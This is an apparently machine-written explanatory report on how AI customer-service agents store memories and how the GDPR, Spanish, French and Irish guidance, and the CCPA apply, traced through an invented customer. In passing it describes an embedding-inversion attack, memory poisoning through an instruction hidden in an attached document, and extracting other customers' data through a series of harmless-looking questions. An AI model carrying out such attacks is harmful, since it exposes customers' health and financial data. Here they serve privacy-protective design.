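# Privacy of AI Agent Memory: On-Device and Federated Storage of Customer Interactions under the GDPR and CCPA

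## What an agent memory store holds and where it can be kept

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to pursue a goal such as settling a billing question or rebooking a flight. Many companies now use such agents to serve customers. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so developers add an agent memory store, which consists of files and databases outside the model where the agent keeps information for later sessions. The store spares customers from repeating themselves, but it also builds up a written record of what they have said about their health and money. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) are both relevant to that record.

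Engineers have proposed two ways of keeping the record off the company's servers. On-device storage puts the memory store on the customer's phone or computer. Federated learning lets many devices improve a shared model while the raw conversations stay on each device. Whether either works depends on what the store contains, and it can hold a single sentence from a customer in several forms.

Ana, an invented customer, tells her telecom company's support agent in April that she missed a payment because she was in hospital in March. She asks the company to call her in the evening, and the agent sets up a payment plan.

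### What stays in the model and what goes into the store

People use the word "memory" for several different things. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes what a model learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters or "weights", from what it is given during the current exchange (its context) and from what the application saves for future use. Ana's message almost certainly doesn't change the weights. Even within one conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. The company could later train a new model on Ana's transcript, but that would be a separate act with a separate purpose.

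Context and saved memory also have different lifespans. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, says that the system deletes context when a task ends but keeps memory from task to task. How the data is stored also matters legally, because the company can search saved memories much like an ordinary customer database and can in principle find and delete Ana's entry, whereas nobody can look up a row for her in a model's weights. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the store as a form of memorisation in its own right, to be judged by what it helps the agent recall, what an attacker can extract from it and what it can really erase.

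### How a conversation becomes a memory

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the process as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, reads the relevant part of its memory *M* and chooses an action *a*. An update function *U* then produces the next state of the memory:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t))

Here *o* is feedback from the environment and *r* is any signal of success. Du stresses that, besides appending, *U* in a well-designed system summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. So the store after Ana's conversation is not simply the old store plus one transcript.

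According to AWS's *How it works*, the documentation for Amazon's commercial AgentCore Memory service, the service saves each message as a timestamped event, under one identifier for the customer and another for the session, and does not alter it afterwards. In the background, a language model then extracts what seems worth keeping from these events. During the next step, consolidation, a model compares each new item with the existing memories and adds it, merges it into an older entry or skips it. The service can also write a running summary of each session.

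The extraction step largely determines what the company will know about Ana next year. AWS's default prompt for extracting facts instructs the model to record personal information "such as life events, personal experience, and preferences", along with any dates and places the customer gives. A hospital stay in March fits that description closely. AWS also offers a strategy that collects only preferences, with a default prompt that instructs the model to skip unrelated personal details. That strategy would probably record Ana's preference for evening calls and omit the hospital stay. The developer's choice between the two strategies therefore strongly affects whether health information enters long-term memory.

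Customers seldom make this choice themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users, who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. Only 4% followed a message in which the researchers' word search detected a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a telecom help desk, but the mechanism is similar. When a memory is saved also affects what the customer can notice. According to LangChain's *Memory overview*, a guide for agent developers, an agent that writes memories during the conversation can tell the user what it has saved, while writing them in the background avoids delay.

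To find memories by meaning instead of by exact wording, the application converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and a common measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Suppose Ana writes again in June to ask whether she can pay late. The application embeds her question, picks the few stored memories with the highest scores and puts their text in the prompt with the question. The model then answers as if it remembered the hospital. The application can find that memory even though "pay late" and "missed payment" share only the root "pay".

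Text can sometimes be recovered from its embedding, even though the embedding looks meaningless to a human reader. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes an attack that uses two trained models. The first reconstructs a text from its embedding. The second compares the embedding of that reconstruction with the original embedding and revises the wording, for up to five rounds. Against a commercial OpenAI model that turns any text into 1,536 numbers, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capitals. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "Customer missed the March payment because she was in hospital." They were questions put to a chatbot, many perhaps in stock phrasing, rather than medical notes, so the rate for that sentence could well be lower. The risk is still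 high enough that a careful operator should treat an embedding as a copy of the text.

Models also use retrieved memories to write new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how a model sees related older memories before it writes a new one, so a detail can pass from a message into a summary and then into a customer profile. In the paper's run on a standard set of long test conversations, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue. That is about one memory for every three turns, so the model writes most of what a store holds, as the paper claims, only if the operator discards the original turns. When the researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations, a small model reproduced 14 of them exactly in memories it wrote later. Search indexes, tables of past versions and backups accumulate further copies.

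*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's handling of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, acting on, sharing and forgetting it. Most of the privacy problems arise in sharing and forgetting, although engineers build memory stores for the other four phases.

### Facts, episodes, procedures and logs

Developers classify long-term memories with terms borrowed from psychology. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the central distinction to Endel Tulving's 1972 work, which separated episodic memory, tied to a time and a context, from semantic memory, which is free of context. For agents, semantic memory holds facts ("prefers calls in the evening"), episodic memory holds past events and actions (the April conversation and how the agent handled it), and procedural memory holds instructions for doing a task.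 Agents rarely update procedural memory by changing the model's weights. LangChain observes that they more commonly rewrite their own prompts based on recent conversations. The analogy with human memory is limited, since retrieved episodes are "engineered records, not human recollections" (*Learning to Remember*, 2026).

A memory's category is a poor guide to whose information it contains. LangChain's example of semantic memory is a set of facts about one user. Du's example is a support agent's rule, derived from hundreds of returns, that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. Both are semantic memories, but the facts belong in one customer's file, while the rule is used for all customers. Episodic memory can also be used across customers, because developers often put old episodes in the prompt as worked examples, and nothing in the technique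 restricts Ana's episode to her own later calls.

Besides its working memory, an agent system keeps activity logs, which record what each component did. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, calls these logs "shadow memory". A company can use them to audit its agent and investigate an attack, but they may also contain the whole prompt, including any memories the application retrieved. If one language model serves several departments, its logs hold personal information from all of them.

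Ana's few sentences can therefore leave at least five things behind.

| What remains | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message, with the time, her customer number and a session number |
| Key fact | "Customer missed the March payment because she was in hospital." |
| Embedding | The same fact as a list of numbers |
| Log line | The time, the tool the agent used and the prompt it worked from |
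| Shared lesson | "Offer a payment plan when illness caused the missed payment." |

The transcript is an interaction record, a stored trace of one exchange that the company can link to Ana. The key fact, the embedding and the log line are derived copies, which are made from the interaction record and may still carry its content. A shared lesson is written guidance drawn from one customer's interactions and made available to agents that serve others. The lesson in the table names nobody, and after a hundred similar cases it would hardly point to Ana. But a lesson drawn from her case alone might point to her if it included the month and her town. AWS's service can generate lessons across all of a company's customers, and AWS advises developers to consider the privacy implications. The service's default prompt for summarising episodes includes an instruction to leave out personally identifiable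 information, but the model may not follow it.

The same fact can move between formats, so format alone is not enough to classify what a memory store holds. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) surveys agents that learn by changing their memories, prompts, skills or model parameters, and examines how moving a private fact from one of these to another affects privacy.

### Where the records can sit

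Agent memory is usually kept on a server that the telecom company owns or rents from a cloud provider. Every channel can then use the same memory, so Ana can write from her phone one day and call from a landline the next. The company can search, correct, delete and combine records centrally. The memory's internal layout greatly affects how records can be combined. The AEPD describes a range of layouts, from one large repository in which the agent selects what to use, to separate compartments for each purpose, case and user.

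In the second arrangement, the store is kept on Ana's phone, inside the company's app, and a small language model on the phone reads it. The company's servers need not receive the key fact or its embedding. They will still hold her billing history and the payment plan, because the company cannot run its accounts from customers' phones. An employee who calls Ana back will not know to wait until evening unless the phone sends that preference to the company.

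Phones often lack the power to run the strongest models, so many designs keep the store on the device but call a model in the cloud. The phone searches Ana's memories and sends the relevant ones with her question. The main privacy risk is then how the cloud provider handles those memories. One response is attested cloud processing, in which servers prove cryptographically to the device which software they run. Another is to limit what enters memory. *MemPrivacy* (2026), a design for agents split between device and cloud, grades information by sensitivity and by default keeps direct identifiers out of general long-term memory.

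Finally, a federation shares what participants learn while leaving their records in place. Each phone, or each company in a group, uses its own data to compute a change to a shared model's numbers, called a model update. It sends only this update to a coordinator, which combines the updates into a better model. The method suits general patterns, such as which payment plans customers manage to keep up. Calling Ana at the right time still requires a record about her somewhere, so federated learning can add to a memory store but not replace it.

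### Whose data they are, and who answers for them

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ana's transcript qualifies, and so does the key fact as long as it is stored under her customer number. The law protects special categories of data more strictly, including information about health and the use of health care. Ana's hospital stay is therefore special-category data even though she never named an illness. Dash and colleagues had a language model apply the GDPR's definitions to the ChatGPT memories. It marked 28% as personal data and 7% as special-category data, most often about health. The 28% is probably too low as a legal estimate because the model classified each entry by its text alone. An entry such as "Prefers calls in the evening" looks impersonal out of context but is personal data in Ana's file because it relates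 to her.

The definition of personal data is under political discussion. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced the member states' position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that this position keeps the existing definition and that the EU's institutions had yet to negotiate with each other.

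California's counterpart is "personal information", which covers information that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Loomba and Leong point out that the CCPA expressly includes inferences used to profile a consumer. If the agent noted that Ana was likely to miss further payments, that guess could be as regulated as her own words.

Both laws assign duties by role. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the telecom company is the controller, and a firm that hosts the memory store for it would be a processor. The CCPA's near equivalents are the "business" and the "service provider". None of these definitions depends on who owns the device that stores the data. A company that designs an app to record its customers' payment troubles on their own phones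 may still be deciding why and how those data are processed, and so may remain their controller even if it never sees them.

The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, but not the companies that provide the tools they use to do it. The CCPA protects California residents and applies to for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue, the number of residents or households whose information they buy, sell or share, and the proportion of revenue that comes from selling or sharing that information. The GDPR would therefore govern Ana's records if she lived in Valencia, while the CCPA would apply if she lived in Sacramento and had a large provider.

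Four questions apply to any of these arrangements, whichever law governs. The first is what data the arrangement minimises, for example whether the hospital stay goes unrecorded or is only stored somewhere else. The second is which of the five items in the table the company can find and erase if Ana asks for deletion. The third is what passes from her case to other customers, whether as a written lesson or through a change in a shared model. The fourth is how much of the protection is guaranteed under stated assumptions, even if an employee is careless or a model fails to follow its prompt, and how much depends on people and software behaving as promised.

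## Spain's guidance on agent memory and the GDPR's limits on what may be kept

If Ana lives in Valencia and objects to what her telecom company has stored about her, she can complain to the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on AI agents therefore gives the company a fair idea of how the authority would interpret the GDPR, but it does not determine the outcome of a complaint. The AEPD calls the guidance an introductory study and excludes household use of agents and the development of language models from it.

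The AEPD treats an agent as a new means of doing a job, so a company can begin its legal analysis by asking which rules would apply if a person or an outside firm did the same work. The guidance uses the example of an office assistant who books business trips. In Ana's case, the comparable worker would be a call-centre clerk, who would need to see the missed payment and record the new plan but would have little reason to write down that she had been in hospital. The comparison is limited because a clerk's memory of the call soon fades, while the agent's records remain until somebody deletes them or they expire.

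### One repository or many compartments

The AEPD divides an agent's working memory by how widely the company needs each item. Organisational memory serves every automated task in the company and might include the rule that no payment plan may exceed six months. Other memory belongs to a single processing activity, which is a set of operations with a common purpose. For example, billing support needs the list of available plans, but technical support doesn't. Within an activity, each case has its own memory, such as Ana's missed payment. The last kind of memory is about the agent's user. In the guidance's customer-service example the users are employees, so this memory might record that a supervisor likes short summaries.

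Ana's wish for evening calls will outlast the April case, so it doesn't fit neatly into memory divided by case. The AEPD notes that some activities can divide memory by client instead. A support agent probably needs both. Contact preferences can be kept in a compartment for the customer, while the reasons for one missed payment stay with the case and are deleted with it.

The two extreme layouts in the guidance, a single repository and a fully divided store, differ mainly in what enforces the boundaries between memories. With a single repository, only the agent's selection of memories keeps Ana's hospital stay out of a conversation about her router, and that selection depends on similarity scores and on a model following its instructions. With full division, the application never opens the billing compartment during a technical call, so a mistake by the model can't bring the hospital stay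 into the conversation.

Many arrangements lie between these extremes, and the AEPD lets the company choose. The options include physically separate databases, a rigid logical division or a search that relies on catalogue labels, and they differ considerably in strength. Labels protect Ana only if somebody, or more probably a model, has labelled each memory correctly and the application filters by label before passing any text to the agent's model.

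The AEPD returns to customer service to show the risk of an undivided memory. If the agent stores personal details from every case together, a customer could word questions so that the answers reveal something about other customers or employees. An attacker can piece together confidential information from a series of harmless-looking questions, so no single answer need look like a breach. For example, a caller might ask what reasons the company accepts for late payment, then whether anybody in a certain town received a plan in April, then what that person's circumstances were.

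Dividing memory can keep an agent from seeing information it needs. Suppose Ana is also disputing a charge for a broadband fault that technical support has on file. A billing agent without access to that file will ask her to explain the fault again, and may demand money she doesn't owe. The company can let technical support share only the dates of the fault with the billing agent. But someone has to foresee the need and build the link, which is presumably why a single repository appeals to developers.

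### Problems inside a compartment

Even a well-divided store can hold data it shouldn't. The AEPD wants companies to have a clear policy on which data is relevant to each activity, and accepts that they may write it as a prompt when a language model sorts the data. In its example, login credentials that a user supplied for one purpose should not be available when a different task calls for credentials.

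The stored context should also be complete, current and free of contradictions, especially if the agent will draw conclusions about people from it. The AEPD applies this standard to both summaries and long-term memories. If Ana asks in July for morning calls and the application adds the new preference without removing the old one, the agent may follow either. A bad summary can do more harm. If it turns Ana's single hospital stay into "customer has ongoing health problems", the company holds a false statement about her health, and later summaries may repeat it.

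The guidance limits what the agent retains to the minimum it needs to operate. This limit also covers information from which somebody could infer a profile of the user, the customer or a third party. The memory's integrity is also a concern because stored text influences what the agent does later. An attacker who gets an instruction into memory, for instance in a document attached to a complaint, may change the agent's behaviour long after the complaint is closed.

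Activity logs support audits and discourage abuse by staff, but they can also grow into what the AEPD calls "hyper-surveillance". The authority treats this as an effect rather than a risk because it is certain to happen, since the recording is itself the intrusion. The logs also create risks, including leaks, breaches of confidentiality by the people who manage them, and reuse of their contents for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model.

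### The GDPR's rules and Ana's record

These recommendations rest on general rules that are not specific to agents. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets a company collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing incompatible with them. The company must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data, as the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains. "Improving our service" would be a poor description of why a company remembers a hospital stay. "Carrying out the payment plan" is specific, and the company does not need to remember the hospital stay for that purpose, because the plan works the same way whatever the reason for it.

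Under data minimisation, the purpose determines how much personal data an agent may process. The University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* states that data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person and never receive the other names. Similarly, when Ana asks a support agent in June whether she can pay late, the application can check with the billing system whether her plan permits a deferral and receive a yes or a no, without giving the model her payment history.

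Minimisation also applies to each step within a task. The AEPD describes an agent that answers emails. The step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse its content. By the same reasoning, the component that schedules a call to Ana needs her number and the time of the call, but not its subject.

Storage limitation restricts how long a company may keep data "in a form which permits identification", according to the text reproduced by the Carter Center. The company can therefore comply by deleting a record or removing every link between it and Ana, although it is often hard to tell when information has really become anonymous. The accuracy principle requires the company to keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date. Article 5 also makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it complies with these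 principles, so the company would have to explain why the store contained the hospital stay if the AEPD asked.

Article 6 requires a legal basis for all processing. CIANum lists the six bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, legitimate interests and the protection of vital interests. According to the AEPD, a company that replaces a clerk with an agent needs no new basis if the agent does no additional processing, but long-term memory usually involves some. The contract with Ana covers her payment plan, but remembering details of the conversation for future calls would probably require her consent or a legitimate interest of the company. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must identify the interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it and check that Ana's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

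The European Commission proposed to make this easier by adding a legitimate-interest basis for AI processing to the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a compromise text circulated among the member states on 21 May had deleted the proposal. The amendments are still under negotiation, so a company has to apply the existing legitimate-interest test.

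Article 9 is the main obstacle to keeping a record of Ana's hospital stay. It prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. The AEPD reminds companies that they need such an exception as well as a legal basis. The exceptions include explicit consent, but not the performance of a contract or a company's legitimate interest. Ana did not give explicit consent merely by mentioning the hospital. Her consent would also hardly be free if the company offered the payment plan only to customers who agreed to let it store their reasons.

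Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into their systems and to choose default settings that limit processing to what each purpose needs. The duty applies both when a company selects its tools and when it uses them. The AEPD warns against a "default memory" of unnecessary data. Amazon's default extraction prompt, which instructs a model to record life events and personal experience, looks like such a setting. Although Amazon wrote the prompt, the telecom company, as controller, is responsible for leaving it in place.

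The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for any of this. The periods below are judgements that the company would have to defend, and another business might have grounds for different ones.

| Item | Purpose | Possible basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and payment plan | Collecting what Ana owes | Contract, then accounting law | Until she has paid, then as long as accounting law requires |
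| Evening calls | Reaching her | Legitimate interests | Until she changes her mind or leaves, with a yearly check |
| Hospital stay | None once the plan is in place | Explicit consent only | Not at all, unless she asks the company to remember it |
| Transcript | Proving what the agent promised | Legitimate interests | A few months after the case closes, without the health details |
| Embedding | Finding the text behind it | The same as for that text | No longer than that text |
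| Log line | Security and audit | Legitimate interests | A few weeks, without the content of messages |
| "Likely to miss further payments" | Predicting debt | Hard to find after one missed payment | Not at all |

The transcript is the most difficult item because it is the best evidence if Ana and the company later disagree about the plan's terms, but it also contains the sentence about the hospital. Article 9 has an exception for legal claims, which could cover a real dispute. Keeping every customer's health details in case a dispute arises would stretch that exception a long way. Removing the sentence early is safer, but if the memory service never alters saved messages, as Amazon's documentation describes, the company has to remove it before saving the message.

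### Usefulness and necessity

There are good reasons to let an agent remember more than this. Customers dislike repeating themselves, and someone with a long illness may find it painful to explain it on every call. It is also impossible to tell in April which details will matter in November. CIANum accepts that persistent memory helps agents adapt their answers and carry out tasks better, and that precise user profiles make agents highly efficient. Remembering more may also make the agent's picture of a customer more accurate. An agent that knows only that Ana missed a payment might treat her as unreliable, whereas the hospital stay explains the lapse.

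Necessity is a stricter standard than usefulness. A company can test for it by removing an item and checking what the agent can no longer do. Without a record that Ana prefers evening calls, an employee calls her at noon and misses her. Without the record of her hospital stay, the agent can still answer her June question by looking up the plan and the rules on deferral, unless those rules treat illness differently. If they do, the company can record the result, for example "deferral allowed until September", and drop the reason. That note also answers most of the argument from accuracy, since it shows that the company agreed to the delay. A label such as "medical hardship" would be a poor substitute because it still reveals something about her health.

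Keeping data for unforeseen needs is harder to justify. Much of an assistant's value may come from connections that nobody planned, and CIANum observes that agents keep data partly to anticipate what users will want, though the need for all these data is not always easy to demonstrate. Article 5 requires the company to demonstrate that need, and the mere chance that a fact will prove useful is weak evidence. For facts of low sensitivity, an early expiry date seems a reasonable compromise.

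The AEPD suggests going further and letting unused entries expire. This is sensible, but how often an entry is used is poor evidence of whether it is needed. An application that searches by similarity may retrieve the hospital memory almost every time Ana mentions a payment, whether or not it affects the answer. The memory would then appear to be in constant use and would never expire.

If a customer would prefer not to repeat herself, the agent can offer to remember the illness, explain what the company will use the information for and let her withdraw her consent later. This adds one question to the conversation and gives the company an exception under Article 9 that it cannot get by extracting the information without asking.

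Companies also want broad memory so that their agents can serve other customers better. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that stores a complaint to respond better to similar ones. It tells the company to consider whether the agent needs the past customer's personal data for that, and whether it is lawful to process those data each time the agent serves somebody else. In Ana's case, the agent fairly clearly doesn't need her personal data, since the lesson about payment plans is useful without her name, the month or the hospital.

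### Spanish and French proposals for controlling memory

The AEPD's guidance recommends, in its chapter on measures, that a company be able to search its agent's memory by content, restrict the use of an entry, erase it and trace who had access to it. The company should also set retention periods for each category of data and each component. The guidance recommends regular cleaning too, which includes checking entries against each other, deleting stray credentials and condensing long records, which may also leave an attacker less to extract.

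Two of the measures are more specific to agents. The AEPD wants companies to separate personalisation from matters of substance, so that what the agent remembers about a user cannot influence certain decisions. Applied to customers, this would mean that the agent's memories of Ana could determine when the company calls her but not whether she qualifies for a plan. The guidance also proposes that a language model shared by several activities log each request's source and type, but not its content. Each activity would keep its own log of the content under its own rules. This would stop the shared model's log from becoming a second record of customers' data.

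The AEPD also recommends that companies be able to switch off persistent memory, by default or at the user's choice, and if necessary only for high-risk steps. In a footnote, it distinguishes this from prompting the model to disregard what is stored. The difference matters a great deal to Ana, because switching memory off means there is no new entry to leak, while a prompt leaves the entry in place and relies on the model to ignore it.

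The AEPD warns against piling up safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". But it gives no figures on how well compartments, filters or cleaning perform, so a company has to test them on its own system.

The French note, which the data protection authority CNIL and CIANum published in July 2026, has a weaker legal status. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as exploratory and non-binding. CIANum concedes that the problem is unsolved and its proposals unproven. It considers the GDPR's principles sound but difficult to apply to agents. When an agent performs many kinds of task, it is hard to say where one purpose ends, and each new operation may depart from the legal basis the company originally chose. Where several agents each keep their own memory, the company may also lose track of how long it has held a given fact.

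Like the Spanish guidance, the note recommends partitioning memory. CIANum would give each agent its own memory, closed to other agents by default, and would also separate memory by processing activity. Partitioning by agent does little for Ana if one billing agent serves every customer, because that agent's memory would still hold all their data together. She benefits more from the Spanish division by case or client. The difference may arise because the French note mainly concerns people whose own assistants can access their email, calendar and files.

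CIANum also suggests limiting the size of memories and letting their contents expire or be replaced by newer information. Expiry suits the storage rule well. A size limit is cruder, because it may delete Ana's harmless preference for evening calls while keeping yesterday's remark about her health. CIANum also suggests comparing the memories of different agents to catch outdated facts. This would help accuracy, but some component would have to read across the partitions, and the company would need to guard that component more closely than any single agent.

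### Training on memories, and people who never used the agent

So far the company has used Ana's record only to serve customers. It might also want to train a model on thousands of such records. The AEPD treats retraining as an example of use for another purpose. Such use may be lawful, but it needs its own justification, and the company must inform customers before the training starts. The same concern arises if the language model's supplier wants to train on the prompts it receives.

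Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead GDPR supervisor for many large technology companies, took a firmer position on data from private messaging services in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. Several companies it had spoken to planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from these services. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, they committed not to. The DPC described such training as "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

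The Data Protection Commission has now clearly said no to the use of private messages, but it responded differently when Meta planned to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* says that Meta paused that plan in June 2024 after the regulator raised concerns. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, for an opinion, which set out general criteria.

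The new commitments are weaker than a formal ruling. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of companies as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, and the December commitments seem to have come from that approach. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes that the companies are unnamed, so a user cannot check whether the commitments cover a particular assistant. The regulator says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their word and will take further action if necessary.

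The Data Protection Commission's position on health and other special-category data is more qualified. It told the companies that they may not use such data for training unless they comply fully with the GDPR. It obtained commitments from several of them, and discussions continue. This part of the statement applies to Ana more directly than the part about private messages, because her hospital stay is health data wherever she mentions it, while a chat with a telecom company's support agent is not clearly the kind of private message the regulator had in mind.

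The Data Protection Commission expressly limits its statement to training and says it is still assessing other issues raised by agents. It has not decided whether an agent may read a user's messages to answer a question, which facts from them the agent may save for later sessions, or how long it may keep those facts. A company could honour its commitment in full and still fill a memory store from its users' inboxes. Articles 5, 6 and 9 would apply to that store, but the statement does not set out how. A shared lesson drawn from Ana's case and placed in other agents' prompts may not count as training either, because it changes no model's weights, even though it carries something from her conversation to other customers.

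The regulator's concern for people who never used the agent applies to memory as much as to training. When somebody connects an agent to a private messaging account, the people who message that account probably don't know that the agent exists or can process their data. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a support agent. Suppose Ana had told it that her brother Luis drove her to the hospital and would pay the May instalment. The GDPR protects Luis too, even though he is not a customer and has never spoken to the agent.

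If Luis is to pay, the company needs his name and payment details for that instalment, and it can tell him so when it collects them. It has no use for the fact that he drove Ana. Dividing the store by customer doesn't help him here and may make that fact harder to find, because it is stored under Ana's number and he has none. The AEPD recommends that companies be able to search memory by content, which would let an employee look for his name if he asked. But he would first have to suspect that the company had a record of him, so he is more reliably protected if the agent doesn't save the detail.

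## California's rules applied to a customer-service agent

If Ana lived in Sacramento instead of Valencia, her telecom company could store what she told its agent without first establishing a legal basis. The CCPA lets a business collect personal information once it has given notice, then restricts how the business uses the information and how long it keeps it. The statute's definitions largely settle who has which duties. *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI-related legislation, reproduces them as amended in 2025. Most of the practical detail is in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes these rules and enforces them alongside the state's attorney general. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026.

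### Notice and retention

The company must give Ana a "notice at collection" before or when it collects her information. The notice lists each category of information, its purposes, whether the company sells or shares it, and how long the company intends to keep it. A website can link to the notice, and an employee or a voice agent can read it out on a call. Under the CPPA's rules, the company may collect only the categories listed in the notice, and it may not collect any information from the consumer without giving one.

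That last rule is awkward for any company that lets customers type freely. The statute's definition of collection includes receiving information from a consumer, so the company collects health information when Ana mentions the hospital, even without asking for it. A notice written for billing forms probably covers names, addresses and payment history. Once an agent answers customers in open conversation, it is safer to list health information too, with a short retention period. Listing everything a customer might mention would be accurate, but it would make the notice nearly useless.

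Ana's brother Luis, who drove her to the hospital, also counts as a consumer if he lives in California, because the statute protects residents whether or not they buy anything. But a company does not have to give him a notice at collection if it does not collect his information directly from him and does not sell or share it. He would have no more reason to suspect the company had a record of him than in Spain.

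The company may keep information for no longer than is "reasonably necessary for that disclosed purpose", according to the statutory text reproduced by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Sec. 4. General Duties of Businesses that Collect Consumers’ Personal Information*. Disclosing a long retention period therefore doesn't by itself make it lawful. If the company can't state a period, it must state the criteria it will use to set one.

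Agent memory makes it hard for even an honest company to state how long it keeps information. The law calls for a retention period for each category of information, but the store may hold several copies of the fact that Ana missed a payment. If the company deletes the transcript after three months but keeps the embedding for two years, it should disclose a period of two years.

### What Ana would reasonably expect

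The main restriction on the company has two steps. First, its purpose must either match what consumers reasonably expect or be another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Second, the information it collects, uses, keeps or shares must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to that purpose. If the purpose fails the first step, the company needs consumers' consent, which they can generally withdraw at any time.

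The CPPA lists five factors that determine what a consumer reasonably expects. One is the consumer's relationship with the business. Ana contacted her telecom company about a bill, so she expects it to use what she says to settle the bill. In the agency's contrasting example, the user of a flashlight app doesn't expect the app to collect her location. Another factor is the type, nature and amount of information, and a hospital stay is unusual information for a telecom company to have on file. A third is the source of the information and how it was collected. Ana gave the information directly while using a service, so she would expect the company to use it for that service but perhaps not for a different product.

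The remaining factors concern what Ana can see. Specific, prominent disclosures shape expectations, so a chat message saying the agent will remember her preference for evening calls should count for more than a paragraph in a privacy policy. How much the involvement of other firms matters depends on how apparent it is to her. An online shopper knows that a delivery firm will receive her address, but if the chat window shows only the telecom company's name, Ana has little reason to think that an AI supplier also holds the conversation.

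On these factors, remembering the evening calls is easy to defend. Using the hospital stay to decide on the April payment plan also fits what she would expect, since she offered it as her explanation. Keeping a record of the stay for next year's calls is doubtful, and using it to choose which products to sell her would almost certainly need her consent.

When a business uses personal information for a second purpose, it matters how strongly that purpose is linked to the first. The CPPA treats repairing errors in a service the consumer requested as strongly linked to providing that service. The link is weak, in its example, when a cloud storage company uses customers' information to develop unrelated facial recognition. Correcting a fault that made the agent misread Ana's dates resembles repairing errors, while training a model to predict debt from thousands of customers' remarks about illness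 is closer to developing facial recognition.

Whether the information is necessary and proportionate then depends on the minimum needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm, such as encryption or automatic deletion within a set time. The hospital stay is hard to justify as part of the minimum, because the payment plan works without it. Encrypting the note and deleting it after 30 days would reduce the possible harm, but wouldn't give the company a reason to keep it. The company could argue that the minimum is only one of three considerations, and that these safeguards make the note proportionate even if the agent doesn't need it. That argument has some force for facts of marginal use, but it is weak for the hospital stay.

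Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis before it processes anything about Ana, and in practice it would have to ask her before storing the hospital stay. In California, the company may store it without asking if it can defend the record as necessary for a purpose she would expect. Ana then has to find out about the record and object. Who must act first matters more for an agent than for a paper form, because customers rarely notice what an agent saves.

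The two laws are more alike where California does require consent. The statute requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and accepting general terms of use isn't enough. The CPPA adds that the more private choice may not take longer or be harder to make than the less private one. An agent could therefore ask the same question, "May I remember this?", under both laws if "No" was as easy to choose as "Yes".

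California's rules are less strict about rewarding customers who let the company keep their data. If the company gave those customers better service, the regulations would treat this as a financial incentive, which the company must explain in a notice. But the regulations' list of harms that a company may consider includes making a service conditional on information that the service doesn't need.

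### Health information and guesses about the customer

The CCPA's definition of sensitive personal information includes information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". A mention of the hospital in a transcript that nobody has processed further may fall outside this definition, because it has arguably been collected but not analyzed. Once a language model has picked out that mention and saved it as a key fact about Ana, the company would find it hard to deny that it had analyzed the information.

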